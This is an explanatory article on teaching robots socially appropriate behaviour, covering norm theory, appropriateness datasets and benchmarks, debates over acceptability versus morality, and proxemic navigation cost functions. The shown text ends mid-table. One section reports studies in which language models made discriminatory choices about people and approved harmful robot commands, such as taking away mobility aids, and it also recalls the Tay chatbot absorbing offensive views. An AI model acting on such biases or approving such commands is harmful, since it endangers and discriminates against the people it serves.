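# Teaching robots appropriate behaviour: social norms, datasets, benchmarks and verification

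## Norms, context and how robots are trained

Teaching robots appropriate behaviour is a branch of robotics and machine learning that studies how robots behave around people, rather than whether they finish their tasks. Researchers collect human judgements of robot actions, train systems on those judgements and test whether the systems follow the informal rules of the places where they work. Much of the vocabulary comes from social psychology and philosophy, and the rest comes from machine learning.

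Two parents and a small child live in a flat above their neighbours and have a robot vacuum cleaner. Everybody is glad when the robot cleans the living-room carpet at noon on Saturday, but when it cleans the carpet again at midnight, by the same route and equally well, it wakes the child and the neighbours. A score that measured only cleaning would be the same for both runs.

The difference between them is a *norm*, a standard of behaviour that members of a community generally follow, expect of one another and disapprove of breaking. Here, the norm is not to do noisy chores while others sleep. Which norms apply, and how strongly, depends on the *context*, the features of the situation such as place, roles, task, urgency and culture. If a glass has shattered in the hallway, the family may want it cleaned up at midnight despite ten minutes of noise. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements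 for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, count the room, the time of day, the kind of event, the people present and the agent's own role among the elements of context. They also report preliminary research in which people named what one ought to do in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms they named were specific to the scene.

The *social acceptability* of the midnight run depends on whether the family and the neighbours would in fact accept it. They might accept it even if it is morally wrong, or object to it even if it isn't.

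### What people do and what they demand

Malle and colleagues define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, a type of action in a given context, provided that enough members of the community follow the instruction and demand that one another follow it. The *descriptive* side of a norm is what people do, and the *injunctive* side is what they expect and enforce. Queueing for coffee is a norm, but putting milk in it is only a widespread preference, because nobody demands it of anyone else. Breaking a norm often brings criticism or worse, but Malle and colleagues leave punishment out of the definition because a community might follow a norm so reliably that nobody ever has to punish a breach.

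The distinction matters for any machine that learns by watching. A year of video from the flat would show that nobody vacuums at midnight, but not whether the family is holding back for the neighbours' sake or is simply asleep. In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) points out more generally that there is usually nothing to see when people obey a prohibition, and that an observer cannot tell whether an action is prohibited or merely absent without finding out what people believe and expect.

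### Norms as conditional preferences

Bicchieri builds a whole account of norms out of those beliefs and expectations. In the book's first chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, a behavioural rule counts as a social norm in a population if a large enough part of that population meets two conditions:

1. They know that the rule exists and that it applies to situations of this type.
2. They prefer to follow it in such situations, provided they believe (a) that enough other people follow it and (b) that enough other people expect them to follow it, and may be ready to penalise them if they do not.

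Belief (a) is an *empirical expectation* and belief (b) a *normative expectation*. The preference is conditional on both. Brushing one's teeth is not a norm in this sense, because a person who likes clean teeth would go on brushing if everyone else stopped. Night-time quiet is a norm, because a resident who learned that the whole building ran washing machines at two in the morning would see little reason to keep quiet alone. A norm can therefore exist in a population that does not currently follow it, so long as enough people would follow it if they expected the same of others. The same rule can also be a norm in one building and not in the next.

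The conditional preference matters when private interest conflicts with following the norm. Bicchieri illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. The chapter's payoffs fit two neighbours who share a thin wall and would each like to do chores at any hour. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, and the second is B's.

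| | B is quiet at night | B is noisy at night |
|---|---|---|
| **A is quiet at night** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is noisy at night** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

On these payoffs alone, A makes noise, because noise gives A 4 instead of 3 if B is quiet, and 1 instead of 0 if B is noisy. B reasons the same way, so both end up with 1. Neighbours who follow a norm of quiet, and expect it of each other, rank the outcomes differently, from best to worst: both quiet, both noisy, being noisy alone, being quiet alone. Each neighbour now does best by matching what the other does. This makes the dilemma a coordination game with two stable outcomes, and the neighbours' expectations of each other decide which one they reach.

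Bicchieri adds that when people who follow a norm encounter someone breaking it, they revise their estimate of how many others share it and may go back to doing what they prefer. A robot has no such preferences, but neighbours who hear it through the wall at midnight have little reason to see the noise as anything other than its owners breaking the norm.

Bicchieri offers all this as a rational reconstruction, a precise model that yields predictions, rather than a description of how people actually think. People mostly follow norms without thinking. They pick up cues, match the situation to ones they remember and do what is normal there. The game-theoretic model is also static, as Bicchieri admits. It explains why a norm is stable, but not how people arrived at it. Nor does it explain how people recognise the situations a norm covers, and getting a robot to recognise them is a large part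 of its designer's job.

### Conventions and moral norms

A *convention* solves a problem that was a coordination problem from the start. On a trading floor, for example, brokers signal with their fingers how many shares they want to buy or sell. A broker who makes up different signs loses the deal, and nobody feels wronged. Everyone has a selfish reason to do what the others do, so the empirical expectation is enough to keep the practice going.

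On Bicchieri's account, a *moral norm* requires a commitment that does not depend on what others do or expect. A person who thinks killing is wrong has no less reason to refrain if the neighbours start to kill. In practice such commitments can weaken, as Bicchieri acknowledges in a footnote on the testimonies of concentration-camp survivors and SS officers. The distinction between social and moral norms depends on people's attitude to a rule, so the same rule may be a social norm for one person and a moral norm for another. In the flat, most people would condemn a robot that injured the cat, whatever the custom of the building. Evidence about what the neighbours do and expect can establish that a convention or a social norm exists, but it cannot settle a moral question in the same way.

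The boundaries also shift over time. Conventions become social norms when breaking them hurts other people, as reckless driving does, or when the behaviour has come to carry a meaning, as table manners did once they marked out the aristocracy. Bicchieri counts personal distance among the rules that look like conventions but function as social norms. The acceptable distance varies between cultures, but people everywhere find someone who stands too close offensive or even frightening.

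### Distance, speed and resources

Keeping an appropriate distance is one of the behaviours a robot has to get right. *Proxemics* is the study of the distances people keep from one another and what those distances mean. It applies, for example, when a delivery robot hands over a parcel but makes the recipient step back because its arm is a few centimetres from their face.

Urgency can change whether a robot's speed and the danger it poses are acceptable. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (2025) gives the example of a robot passing bystanders at high speed, which is more appropriate when it is carrying urgent medical equipment than when it is on its way back.

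Problems with resource use are less visible. A robot that fills a glass of water and leaves the tap running has reached its goal and may not have alarmed anyone nearby, but the wasted water will add to the bill. Taking a colleague's cup to hold the water is similar, except that it affects one particular person.

### How a robot learns what to do

Malle (2015), in *Teaching robots to behave ethically*, speculates that people may well know more norms than words in their native language. Engineers could hardly write a rule for every norm in every context, which is why much of the work relies on machine learning, where a program finds patterns in examples.

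A *dataset* is a collection of examples. A *label* is the answer that goes with an example, such as the word "cup" for a photograph of a cup. To teach conduct, researchers need an *appropriateness label*, which is a human judgement, supplied by a *rater*, of how fitting a recorded or simulated robot action is in its context. *Mind Your Manners!* (Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes, 2020) introduced an early dataset of this kind, MANNERS-DB, made from simulated domestic scenes. According to *GRACE* (2024), it holds 750 virtual home settings with a humanoid robot called Pepper, and 11,050 human annotations that score eight actions, including vacuuming, from 1 to 5. Each scene also has 29 recorded features, such as the number of people in the room and whether music is playing, so that a program can learn how the score for vacuuming changes with the surroundings.

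Training produces a *policy*, the learned rule by which a robot chooses an action from what it observes. In imitation learning, people steer the robot through a task many times, and the program learns to produce similar movements. In trial-and-error learning, the program receives a number called a *reward* after each action and adjusts the policy to maximise the total reward over time. If a cleaning robot's reward measures only the grams of dust it collects, it earns the same reward for cleaning at midnight as at noon. The designers can subtract a penalty for noise while people sleep, but they have to decide how large the penalty should be, and the robot has to be able to detect that people are asleep.

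For longer tasks, many systems add a *planner*, the part that turns a goal into a sequence of actions. The planner may be a *vision-language model*, a model trained on images and text that can answer questions about a scene or plan actions in it. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave such models a first-person view of a simulated scene, an everyday goal and a list of available actions, and the models returned a sequence of actions. Without any hint about norms, three models' plans reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the relevant unstated norm in only 24.7%. The second figure measures *norm compliance*, the share of test cases in which the robot's actions follow the applicable norm, scored separately from success at the task.

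Researchers compare systems using a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reduces the method to splitting the data in two, letting model builders do as they like with the training set, and ranking their models on the test set. Orr and Kang (2024) quote a stricter definition, in which a benchmark is a dataset and a metric "picked up by a community of researchers as a shared framework". Under this definition, a published test becomes a benchmark only when other groups adopt it.

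### Shared tests for objects and grasping, none for conduct

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used for object recognition, had more than three million images at its launch in 2009 and grew to almost 15 million, according to Communications of the ACM. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the annual competition that used a subset of ImageNet, and the large number of labels was fundamental to that success.

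Manipulation, the grasping and moving of objects, also has shared datasets and benchmarks. Open X-Embodiment pools demonstrations from many different robots. *NarrativeFlow* (Kobayashi, Seno and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a widely used source of training data for vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into robot movements. LIBERO is one of the benchmarks used for testing. *FlowVLA* (2026) calls it standardized and lists four suites of ten tasks, with 50 expert demonstrations per task, or 2,000 in all. Such tests have faults, but because they are shared, the whole field can see and correct them. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), for example, recounts how a modified version of LIBERO, with changed objects, starting states and instructions, exposed how much models relied on memorised behaviour.

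The field has not agreed on a standard benchmark for appropriate robot conduct. In 2018 Rolf, Crook and Steil wrote that it was largely unclear how a machine could learn such conduct. Several datasets have appeared since, but in 2025 *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* still described the benchmarking of social robots as "not yet standardized" and open to bias in favour of whatever story a research group wants to tell. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026), a study of a library robot and two cleaning robots, defines benchmarking as measurement against an accepted standard and presents its own criteria as a step towards one.

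The newest benchmark, *AIRIS* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), is a video test. Its comparison table covers fifteen earlier benchmarks, of which only two, EgoNormia and RobotEQ, deal with compliance with social norms. AIRIS is the only entry that fills every column, but Zhou, Wu and colleagues chose the columns themselves. The differences in scoring rules alone would prevent direct comparison of results across datasets. Annotators for *RobotEQ* (2026) judged whether each candidate behaviour was socially appropriate, while *Mind the Context* (2026) uses ratings from 1 to 5. *InterSocialBench* (2026) records which of several feasible actions a person prefers, along with positive and negative judgements of the same options. The midnight vacuuming would be a "no" in RobotEQ, perhaps a 2 in *Mind the Context* and a failed norm check in NormAct, with no common scale.

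## Should a robot learn what is accepted or what is right?

Vacuuming at midnight and locking a grandmother out on the balcony would both get a "no" in RobotEQ. If everyone in the building came to like late-night cleaning, the vacuuming would be fine, but locking her out would still be wrong. The labels alone don't let a robot distinguish the two cases. Rolf, Crook and Steil argued in 2018 that a learning robot should nevertheless learn what is acceptable.

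### The argument for acceptability

Their argument runs as follows:

1. *People do not agree on ethics.* Much of the debate about ethical machines concerns dilemmas, such as which of two pedestrians a driverless car should hit, and an engineer cannot build in an answer that people do not have.
2. *Societies decide about technology by acceptance.* Whether a machine gets into homes and streets depends on what people will put up with, and they rarely settle on a moral theory beforehand.
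3. *Acceptance is local and gives feedback.* People near a robot complain, step aside or thank it, and it can register these reactions. It has no comparable signal for moral truth.
4. *Therefore*, a robot that adapts to its surroundings should learn what is socially acceptable there.

Rolf and colleagues propose driving this learning with social reward and a built-in need for social contact. *From social interaction to ethical AI*, the University of Oxford's announcement of a talk on the same argument, adds that robots that learn need to be receptive to people's feedback. A designer can make sure that an ordinary appliance behaves ethically before it leaves the factory, but a learning robot keeps changing through contact with people after its designer has approved it.

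Disagreement about ethics is easiest to find in dilemmas, which philosophers construct to divide people, but few people dispute that a robot should not lock anyone out on a balcony. The argument also has a gap, because its premises describe how societies decide and its conclusion recommends what a robot should learn. It needs the further premise that a robot has no better authority on conduct than the people around it. That seems right for the distance to keep in a corridor, where there is little to know beyond what people are comfortable with. It is much less obvious when some of those people treat others badly. According to the talk announcement, machines should comply with moral norms as well as social ones, but they should learn those moral norms from people.

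### Living together without agreement

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, also give an account that does not depend on moral agreement. They think many disagreements would remain even if people knew more and thought for longer. Societies hold together anyway because they have ways of resolving conflicts, from courts and legislatures to the custom of not discussing politics at dinner. Leibo and colleagues object to a common picture of AI alignment, the project of getting AI systems to pursue human intentions or values, in which people share some deep objective and more knowledge and thought would end their disagreements.

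On this theory, appropriateness is whatever guides people by prescribing or ruling out conduct, dress and speech. Among strangers it works through *sanctions*, which are any words or actions that convey approval or disapproval. A norm is the behaviour encouraged when a whole population approves and disapproves of the same things by convention. Malle and colleagues left punishment out of their definition of a norm, but this theory defines norms by sanctioning, which can be as mild as a frown. Some norms are *explicit*, like laws and proverbs. Others are *implicit*, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. People recognise a breach of an implicit norm when they see one, but could not write down a single standard that covers every case.

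The theory has to explain why appropriate behaviour depends on context, is often arbitrary, can change quickly and mostly happens without thought. Two colleagues deep in conversation can cross a busy campus, dodging students on the stairs, without either of them mentioning the junior one's pending promotion. But in a foreign city, the senior colleague might deliberate for a long time over whether to telephone an old acquaintance.

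Rolf and colleagues think a robot should learn what its community accepts. Leibo and colleagues expect people within a community to keep disagreeing about what is acceptable, so some people will disagree with every decision about a shared system. In their view, keeping those people engaged in society matters as much as finding enough people who prefer the decision. Leibo and colleagues propose dividing authority between several levels. Users would adjust what a system treats as appropriate within limits set by communities and app developers, companies would shape the underlying models, and governments would regulate the whole arrangement.

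The two proposals also differ in what the learner starts with. Rolf and colleagues emphasise social interaction. Leibo and colleagues assume a language model that has already learned a great deal from human text. They recall a 2016 example from the AI safety literature, in which a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but put aside a stray mobile phone. Writing a reward that captured the difference seemed hard. A language model has already learned that a wrapper is less likely than a phone to belong to someone, and its users can simply tell it to behave as a human janitor would.

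Leibo and colleagues say that "appropriate" does not map neatly onto "morally good", and point out that people once considered it appropriate to behave as slavery required. They also cite research showing that women are asked to do dull, unrewarding tasks at work, volunteer for them and agree to do them more often than men. Their theory can explain why people enforce such arrangements, but it gives no reason to approve of them.

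### A canteen that serves the cleaners last

Suppose a robot carries lunch trays in a hospital canteen where fifty people eat. By custom, consultants get their food first, then nurses and office staff, and cleaners last. Forty-five of the fifty rate this order 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The five cleaners, whose break is half over by the time they eat, rate it 1, so the average is 3.7. If the robot served people in order of arrival, the forty-five would rate that order 3 and the cleaners would rate it 5, for an average of 3.2. A robot that learned to choose the order with the higher average rating would serve the cleaners last.

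A defender of acceptability can reply that the average is the wrong measure, because social acceptability concerns the people affected, and those most affected have refused. The designers could instead use the lowest rating from any group, which would rule out the present order. But if the consultants then gave serving by arrival a 1, both orders would fail. The designers would have to decide whose refusal counts for more, and relying on acceptability was supposed to let them avoid such questions about fairness.

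The problem is worse if the cleaners also rate the custom 4 because they fear for their jobs. The average rises to 4.0, and the robot's behaviour looks more acceptable because the people it harms have kept quiet. Cleaners who have never eaten anywhere else might even give that rating sincerely. In that case everyone affected accepts the custom, and a robot that has learned only what is acceptable has no reason to change it.

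Leibo and colleagues have a better answer, because their scheme has levels above the canteen. The hospital's management or an equality law could forbid serving by rank, whatever the diners think. This works as long as the higher level is fairer than the lower one, but under racial segregation the law often required the discrimination. The robot's makers can't avoid the difficulty by banning unequal treatment either, because a patient who has to take medicine with food should be served early, and many families serve grandparents first without insulting anyone.

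### Norms that people follow but do not want

The philosophers Coggins and Steinert argue that roboticists have tended to treat norms as good behaviour, when a norm is only what other people expect, and that anyone who still wants to build a norm-following robot should consider the problems this causes. They list seven, including robots that favour the customs of one group, robots that keep following a norm after people have dropped it, and robots that impose the preferences of a majority, or of a few experts, on everyone else. *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (Arnold and Scheutz, 2023) overstates their argument when it says they challenged the idea of norm-compliant robots as a design objective.

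*Pluralistic ignorance* is the most awkward of the seven for a robot that learns by watching. It occurs when most members of a group privately dislike a norm but each believes that the others support it. The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found this among students who disliked heavy drinking but drank anyway to fit in. A robot at their parties would learn that heavy drinking is the norm, and if it served another round, it would appear to support the norm too. Some of the consultants in the canteen may likewise be privately embarrassed by the serving order.

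Researchers can partly remedy this problem by collecting appropriateness labels privately instead of inferring them from public behaviour. However, private labels would not protect the five cleaners from a majority that sincerely likes being served first.

Arnold and Scheutz respond to the general critique by arguing that people who want to change a norm often have to rely on other norms to do it, and that a robot working among people will run into norms whether or not its designers planned for them. Both points are fair, but they show only that a robot needs some grasp of norms, not which norms it should follow.

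### Luck and fixed moral limits

Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, objects to any system that learns norms purely from what people say and do, because it will acquire its teachers' norms whether or not they are decent. Even when such a system arrives at a true belief, it does so by good fortune, which is called *epistemic luck*. Olson's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Within fifteen hours it had called feminism a "cult", and Microsoft took it down the same day. Olson says that removing such material from the training data would help, but that there will always be more of it.

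Olson's remedy is to give the learner moral first principles that training cannot overwrite, such as a principle against harming people. When the system learns a norm, it tries to justify that norm through a chain of reasons ending in one of these principles. It also distinguishes what the population thinks should be done from what should be done. A canteen robot built this way could accurately record that the staff expect cleaners to wait, and still decline to make the cleaners wait.

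To find out whether a system depends on luck, Olson adapts a questionnaire that psychologists have used to study how children distinguish morality from convention. The test has four steps:

1. Train the system on situations with correct labels, some of them moral and some conventional.
2. Ask it which actions are permissible, and why.
3. Train it again on the same situations with the labels reversed, adding false exceptions such as permission to harm people in a coffee shop.
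4. Ask again.

In Olson's proposed test, a system's judgements about conventions should change while its moral judgements stay the same. It might learn that nobody needs a business suit for a meeting any more, but it should still refuse to hit anyone with a bat. A system that merely copies its data would change both kinds of judgement, so it would score perfectly on conventions and zero on morality. Olson reports no results for any system, so the test is more a precise statement of the problem than evidence of a solution. Olson also rejects the shortcut of training a model on carefully chosen ethical examples before releasing it to learn from the public, because millions of bad examples could override that early training and would be easy to supply.

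Olson takes seriously the problem of who chooses the principles. A rule that an engineer writes into a robot rests on somebody's say-so, just as a rule learned from a stranger does, except that the robot has been told to rank the engineer higher. Olson answers that very abstract principles depend less on the outlook of one society, but such principles decide few cases by themselves. Olson admits that a system would need a lot of experience to work out what counts as harming someone. Similarly, "respect the equal worth of people" does not tell a robot whether serving people by rank is an insult or just etiquette, so the disagreement that Rolf and colleagues started from returns.

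Leibo and colleagues would doubt that the principles can be separated from custom. Following the political philosopher Michael Walzer, they argue that people do not build local customs on top of a shared moral core, and that people feel breaches of purely local rules as strongly as moral breaches. Olson relies on research by the psychologist Elliot Turiel and others, which found that even young children treat moral and conventional breaches differently. Both could be right, because a person may be equally upset by a blow and by a rude gesture at a funeral, and still believe that an authority could permit the gesture but not the blow. For much the same reason, Olson's test leaves out the question of how bad an action is, since the answer does not reveal whether a judgement depends on luck.

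A robot could therefore learn conventions and most social norms from the people around it, within a short list of limits that local approval cannot remove. The public would need to agree on those limits, but only on matters such as injury and abuse, where agreement is much easier to reach than on whom a driverless car should hit. The canteen case falls in between, and somebody accountable, such as the hospital's management, would have to decide it.

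### Prejudice in language models

Experiments with language models suggest that robots' dependence on which teachers they happen to have is more than a theoretical worry. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) examined what would happen if a robot's language model knew a personal characteristic of someone nearby, either from conversation or from a guess based on camera images. They used an established method for choosing robot actions, in which a program gives the model an instruction *i* and a fixed set of options *l*, obtains the probability *p*(*l* | *i*) that the model would continue the instruction with each option, and picks the most probable. In one instruction, they told the model that it could stand close to a person, at a moderate distance or far away, and asked where it would stand with, for example,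 a German person. They then changed only the description of the person.

The tests used GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, which newer models have long since replaced. When asked what distance a person would prefer, GPT-3.5 chose "far" only for an autistic person, and Mistral chose it for atheists and Jewish people. When the robot was a security patrol, Mistral assigned a probability of at least 0.7 to "high risk" for Palestinian, Muslim and Middle-Eastern people. GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to blind, mute and paralysed people as partners in a factory task. It also assigned a probability of at least 0.8 to a dirty office if the prompt called the occupant a "gypsy", but showed no such bias for "Romani", another word for the same people.

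In a rescue task, however, both models tended to give low priority to socially dominant groups, such as white and able-bodied people in GPT-3.5's case. The models had therefore not learned a simple rule of serving low-status people last. Their preferences are no fairer than the canteen's custom, and they are harder to predict because they changed with the task and even with the choice of word.

Azeem and colleagues counted the most negative option in each task as harmful, and they accept that this judgement depends on viewpoint and social context. An autistic person might happen to like a robot keeping its distance, although it would be better to ask. The experiment also tested only text models' predictions, with no physical robot or community to react to it, so it cannot show how a robot trained on appropriateness labels would behave. It does show that a model can pick up prejudices from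 human writing without anyone intending to teach them.

In a second set of tests, the same researchers gave models harmful instructions in ordinary language, and some models approved of taking away people's mobility aids. Lindahl (2025), reporting on the work for Carnegie Mellon University, writes that every model tested approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. A fixed limit should stop actions such as taking a wheelchair from its user, whoever gives the order.

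### The purpose behind a norm

Olson (2025) complains in the abstract of a later thesis, *A Formal Theory of Norms*, that Google Assistant does not yet know "that, or why" it should keep quiet about the weather while its owner is asleep. Arnold and Scheutz are concerned with the "why". They use the *spirit of a norm* to mean the unstated purposes and conditions that guide a competent person in following the norm when circumstances change. For example, a driver should not wait for ever at a broken red light. A shopper who brings twelve enormous crates to the express till has kept to its twelve-item limit, but the people behind will still roll their eyes.

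One of their examples comes from Pittsburgh, where a delivery robot stopped on the dropped kerb at a crossing and blocked a person using a wheelchair. The robot may have been following a sensible rule to wait until it was clear to cross. But such a rule exists partly so that everyone can get across, and the person in the wheelchair had no other way off the road.

Arnold and Scheutz doubt that a robot could learn this from observed behaviour. Suppose it has never seen anyone push a stranger in the street, and a distracted pedestrian steps in front of a lorry. A person would push the pedestrian out of the way, breaking a minor norm to prevent a death. The robot has no example to copy, and it has no incentive to act unless its learned reward happens to include the pedestrian's safety.

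They are no more hopeful about training on human ratings. It is unclear whether it would take a hundred examples, a thousand or more to convey "wait for your turn". Raters may also disagree, or have to compare two equally bad actions. Arnold and Scheutz would therefore combine learning from data with explicit reasoning about norms. If a shop manager told a cleaning robot to leave an aisle because a spill had made it unsafe, the robot could use that reason at once, without practising on the spill.

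The best reply is that language models have changed what counts as data. They are trained on a large part of human writing, which includes many explanations of red lights and queues. Leibo and colleagues make this point with the examples of the wrapper and the phone. Yet the models tested in NormAct usually failed to follow the unstated norm when they planned everyday tasks. A model may be able to explain a norm when asked and still not apply it when told only to fetch something.

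Knowing a norm's purpose would also help in the canteen, but only up to a point. If cleaners eat last because their shift used to start later, a robot that knew the reason could notice when the shifts changed and propose a new order. But if the custom exists to show who matters, a robot that understood this would be better at humiliating the cleaners.

### Whether robots answer to the same norms

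People may not hold a robot to the norms they apply to one another. Leibo and colleagues stress that appropriateness depends on role. A man may joke about his own father, but a friend who agrees too heartily causes offence. A robot has its own role, and people are still working out what that role includes. Arnold and Scheutz think that people will not always expect robots to understand the subtleties of a situation, but will expect them, for instance, to let others pass or to warn someone when moving behind them. There is also some evidence that people are more lenient towards a robot that comes too close than towards a person who does.

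If people hold robots to different standards than each other, recordings of people behaving well towards one another are an unreliable guide for robots. A robot that learns from them could be too cautious where people would be lenient with it, or not cautious enough where people would mind a robot more than a person. For example, they might object more to a robot carrying a camera into a bedroom. Raters need to judge a robot performing the action, as they do in MANNERS-DB. Researchers would also have to repeat the ratings, because people who forgive a clumsy robot while it is a novelty may lose patience once robots are common.

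Leniency is a good reason to relax a convention, but a poor one to relax a limit that protects people from harm. The cleaners' lunch is just as late whether a person or a robot serves it. A human server might serve them early on a busy day, while a robot that had thoroughly learned the custom of making them wait would follow it every time.

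## Keeping an appropriate distance

Researchers can most easily test whether people hold robots to human norms by studying distance, because it is measurable in centimetres and people react visibly when someone comes too close. Much of this research starts from four distance zones that the American anthropologist Edward T. Hall described in *The Hidden Dimension* (1966).

### Hall's four zones

| Zone | Distance | Typical use |
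|---|---|---|
| Intimate | up to 0.46 m (18 inches) | Comforting, embracing, whispering |
| Personal | 0.46 to 1.22 m (4 feet) | Talking about personal matters |
| Social | 1.22 to 3.66 m (12 feet) | Working together, impersonal business |
| Public | over 3.66 m | Speeches and formal occasions |

Hall first used changes in the voice to identify distances. The linguist George Trager stood still while Hall talked to him from different distances, and whenever both agreed that Hall's voice had changed, they measured the distance between them. This produced eight distances, which Hall later reduced to four. He also related the boundaries to touch, smell, warmth and sight. The intimate zone ends where people stop feeling each other's body heat, and the personal zone ends where two people with outstretched arms can only just touch fingers.

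Hall based his descriptions on observations of and interviews with healthy middle-class adults, mostly from the north-eastern seaboard of the United States and many of them in business or the professions. He called the zones a first approximation and warned that they did not represent even Americans in general. People move closer in noise or poor light, and an angry person may move closer on purpose. In his account, the distance people choose depends on their relationship, their feelings and what they are doing, which a robot cannot determine by measuring distance alone.

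### From a circle to a cost function

The simplest way to use the zones is to draw a forbidden circle around each person, with a radius of 1.2 m for example, and have the planner treat it as a solid obstacle. This keeps the robot out of everyone's personal zone. But the planner then forbids a distance of 1.19 m and allows 1.21 m without penalty, and in a crowd the circles may leave the robot no route. *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Singamaneni, Bachiller-Burgos et al., 2023) proposes two minimum requirements for calling a robot socially aware: it must detect people and put their safety first, and its behaviour must be designed to minimise disturbance and discomfort, which a fixed circle does only crudely.

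A *cost function* is more flexible. It gives every position a number that is high near a person and falls away gradually, and the planner looks for the route with the lowest combination of length and cost. Suppose a person stands at the origin and faces along the *x*-axis, with *y* measuring distance to the side. A simple cost in the shape of a bell curve is

C(x, y) = exp(−x² / 2a² − y² / 2b²)

where *b* = 0.6 m sets how quickly the cost falls to the sides. Behind the person *a* is also 0.6 m, but in front it is 0.8 + 0.4*v* metres, where *v* is the person's walking speed in metres per second. The cost therefore reaches further ahead than behind, and further still when the person walks faster. These constants are only illustrative, and a designer would have to tune them.

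For someone walking at 1 m/s, *a* is 1.2 m in front, and two positions at the same distance come out very differently:

- 1.2 m straight ahead: C = exp(−1.44 / 2.88) = exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.61
- 1.2 m straight behind: C = exp(−1.44 / 0.72) = exp(−2) ≈ 0.14

If the person stops, the cost of the position in front drops to about 0.32. If the planner treats one unit of cost as equal to 5 m of extra travel and, for simplicity, considers only the closest point of each route, cutting in front of the walker adds the equivalent of 3.0 m and passing behind adds 0.7 m. The robot will therefore travel up to about 2.4 m farther to pass behind.

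Planners usually treat entering someone's personal space as one penalty among several. *Socially Acceptable Behaviour for Robots Approaching Humans using an Adaptable Personal Space* (Jeppesen, Bodenhagen and Krüger, 2017) describes a planner that Kirby and colleagues built for hallways in 2009. It added up weighted penalties for long routes, obstacles, entering personal space, passing on the wrong side, changing speed and turning, and the robot passed oncoming people on the right. The weights determine how much each norm matters relative to the others and to arriving sooner.

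### Where fixed zones fail

A robot has to enter someone's personal space to hand them a drink. Jeppesen and colleagues let an outstretched hand lower the cost around it, so the planner heads for the hand and keeps clear of the rest of the person. The planner adds a positive bell curve centred on the body to a negative one centred on the hand. If the body's curve has a height of 1 and a spread of 0.6 m, the cost 0.6 m to the person's left is 0.61. If the person holds out a hand there, and its curve has a height of −0.8, the cost at that spot falls to −0.19, while the cost at the same distance on the right stays at about 0.61.

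They tested the idea with online videos of a simulated robot serving a seated man, and 36 to 39 people answered each question. Viewers were less inclined to say that the robot came too close on the way, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the model had no effect. Viewers also found the robot's intention less clear than when it drove straight at the man. When the robot curved round him while facing him throughout, one viewer called it "predatory" and another "waiterly". Videos are only a rough guide to how people respond to a real robot. An earlier comparison by Woods and colleagues found 60 to 80% agreement between video and live trials on where a robot should stop.

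In a corridor 1.5 m wide, a robot that must stay 1.2 m from a person cannot get past, wherever the person walks. People pass each other by moving to one side and briefly accepting a distance that would be rude in an empty hall. Which side they take is a local convention, like driving on the left or right, and *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) recommends that robots find out what it is and follow it.

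Conversations cause the opposite problem. Two colleagues talking 3 m apart leave a gap of 60 cm between their circles, so a slim robot could roll between them without entering either circle, but it would still intrude on the space they share. The same goes for the space between a visitor and a painting. *A Deep Learning Approach To Multi-Context Socially-Aware Navigation* (2021) describes a robot that first classifies the situation as a hallway, an art gallery, a conversation group or a queue, then plans a path to suit it. In tests, the robot kept to the norms of all four settings. The method depends on classifying the situation correctly, since a robot that mistook a queue for a conversation might join it in the middle.

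### Waiting for a lift

In a crowded lift, strangers stand within each other's intimate zone. Hall noticed that they compensate by keeping still, holding their hands at their sides or on a rail, and staring into the distance. A robot that always kept a fixed distance from people could not get in. Where the robot waits also matters, because people in a lift lobby infer from where others stand whether they mean to board and in what order.

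Racca, Willamowski and colleagues (2025), in *Robots Waiting for the Elevator*, studied this problem at Naver Labs Europe, a research laboratory whose parent company runs delivery robots in a Korean office building. They turned findings from sociology and their own observations of lift users into nine maps of the floor, plus simpler maps of where things and people are. Each map gives every spot a score from 0 to 1. The proxemics map subtracts a bell curve for each person and, unlike the cost function above, penalises spots in front of and behind a person more than spots beside them. Other maps lower the scores in front of the doors, around the call buttons and in the *transactional space* between waiting people and the lift. Adam Kendon used this term for the space in front of people that they try to control during a shared activity.

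The norms conflict. A robot can often see into the lift best from directly in front of the doors, where it would block anyone getting out. Racca and colleagues show in their conference slides that requiring the robot to follow every norm at once often left it nowhere to wait, and that averaging the norms did not help. People in lobbies manage because they ignore some norms when space is short, and because they can quickly step aside.

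So the researchers trained models to make the trade-off. A program generated 125 lobby scenes with up to six people, and a sociologist and an interaction designer marked where a robot could acceptably wait. They did this for two missions, "yielding", in which the robot lets everybody board first, and "priority", in which it tries to board before them. Each annotation took about two minutes. On the 50 scenes that both experts marked, their agreement was 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so even specialists who knew the robot and the norms often drew different areas.

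The score for a model was the area that it and the expert both marked, divided by the area that either marked. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and the researchers aimed for 0.4. These are average scores on 13 scenes that they rebuilt from video of a real lobby:

| Method | Yielding | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Obey every norm at once, no training | 0.147 | 0.122 |
| Small network judging one spot at a time, without norm maps | 0.106 | 0.017 |
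| The same network with norm maps | 0.400 | 0.171 |
| Small image network, without norm maps | 0.045 | 0.001 |
| The same network with norm maps | 0.318 | 0.200 |

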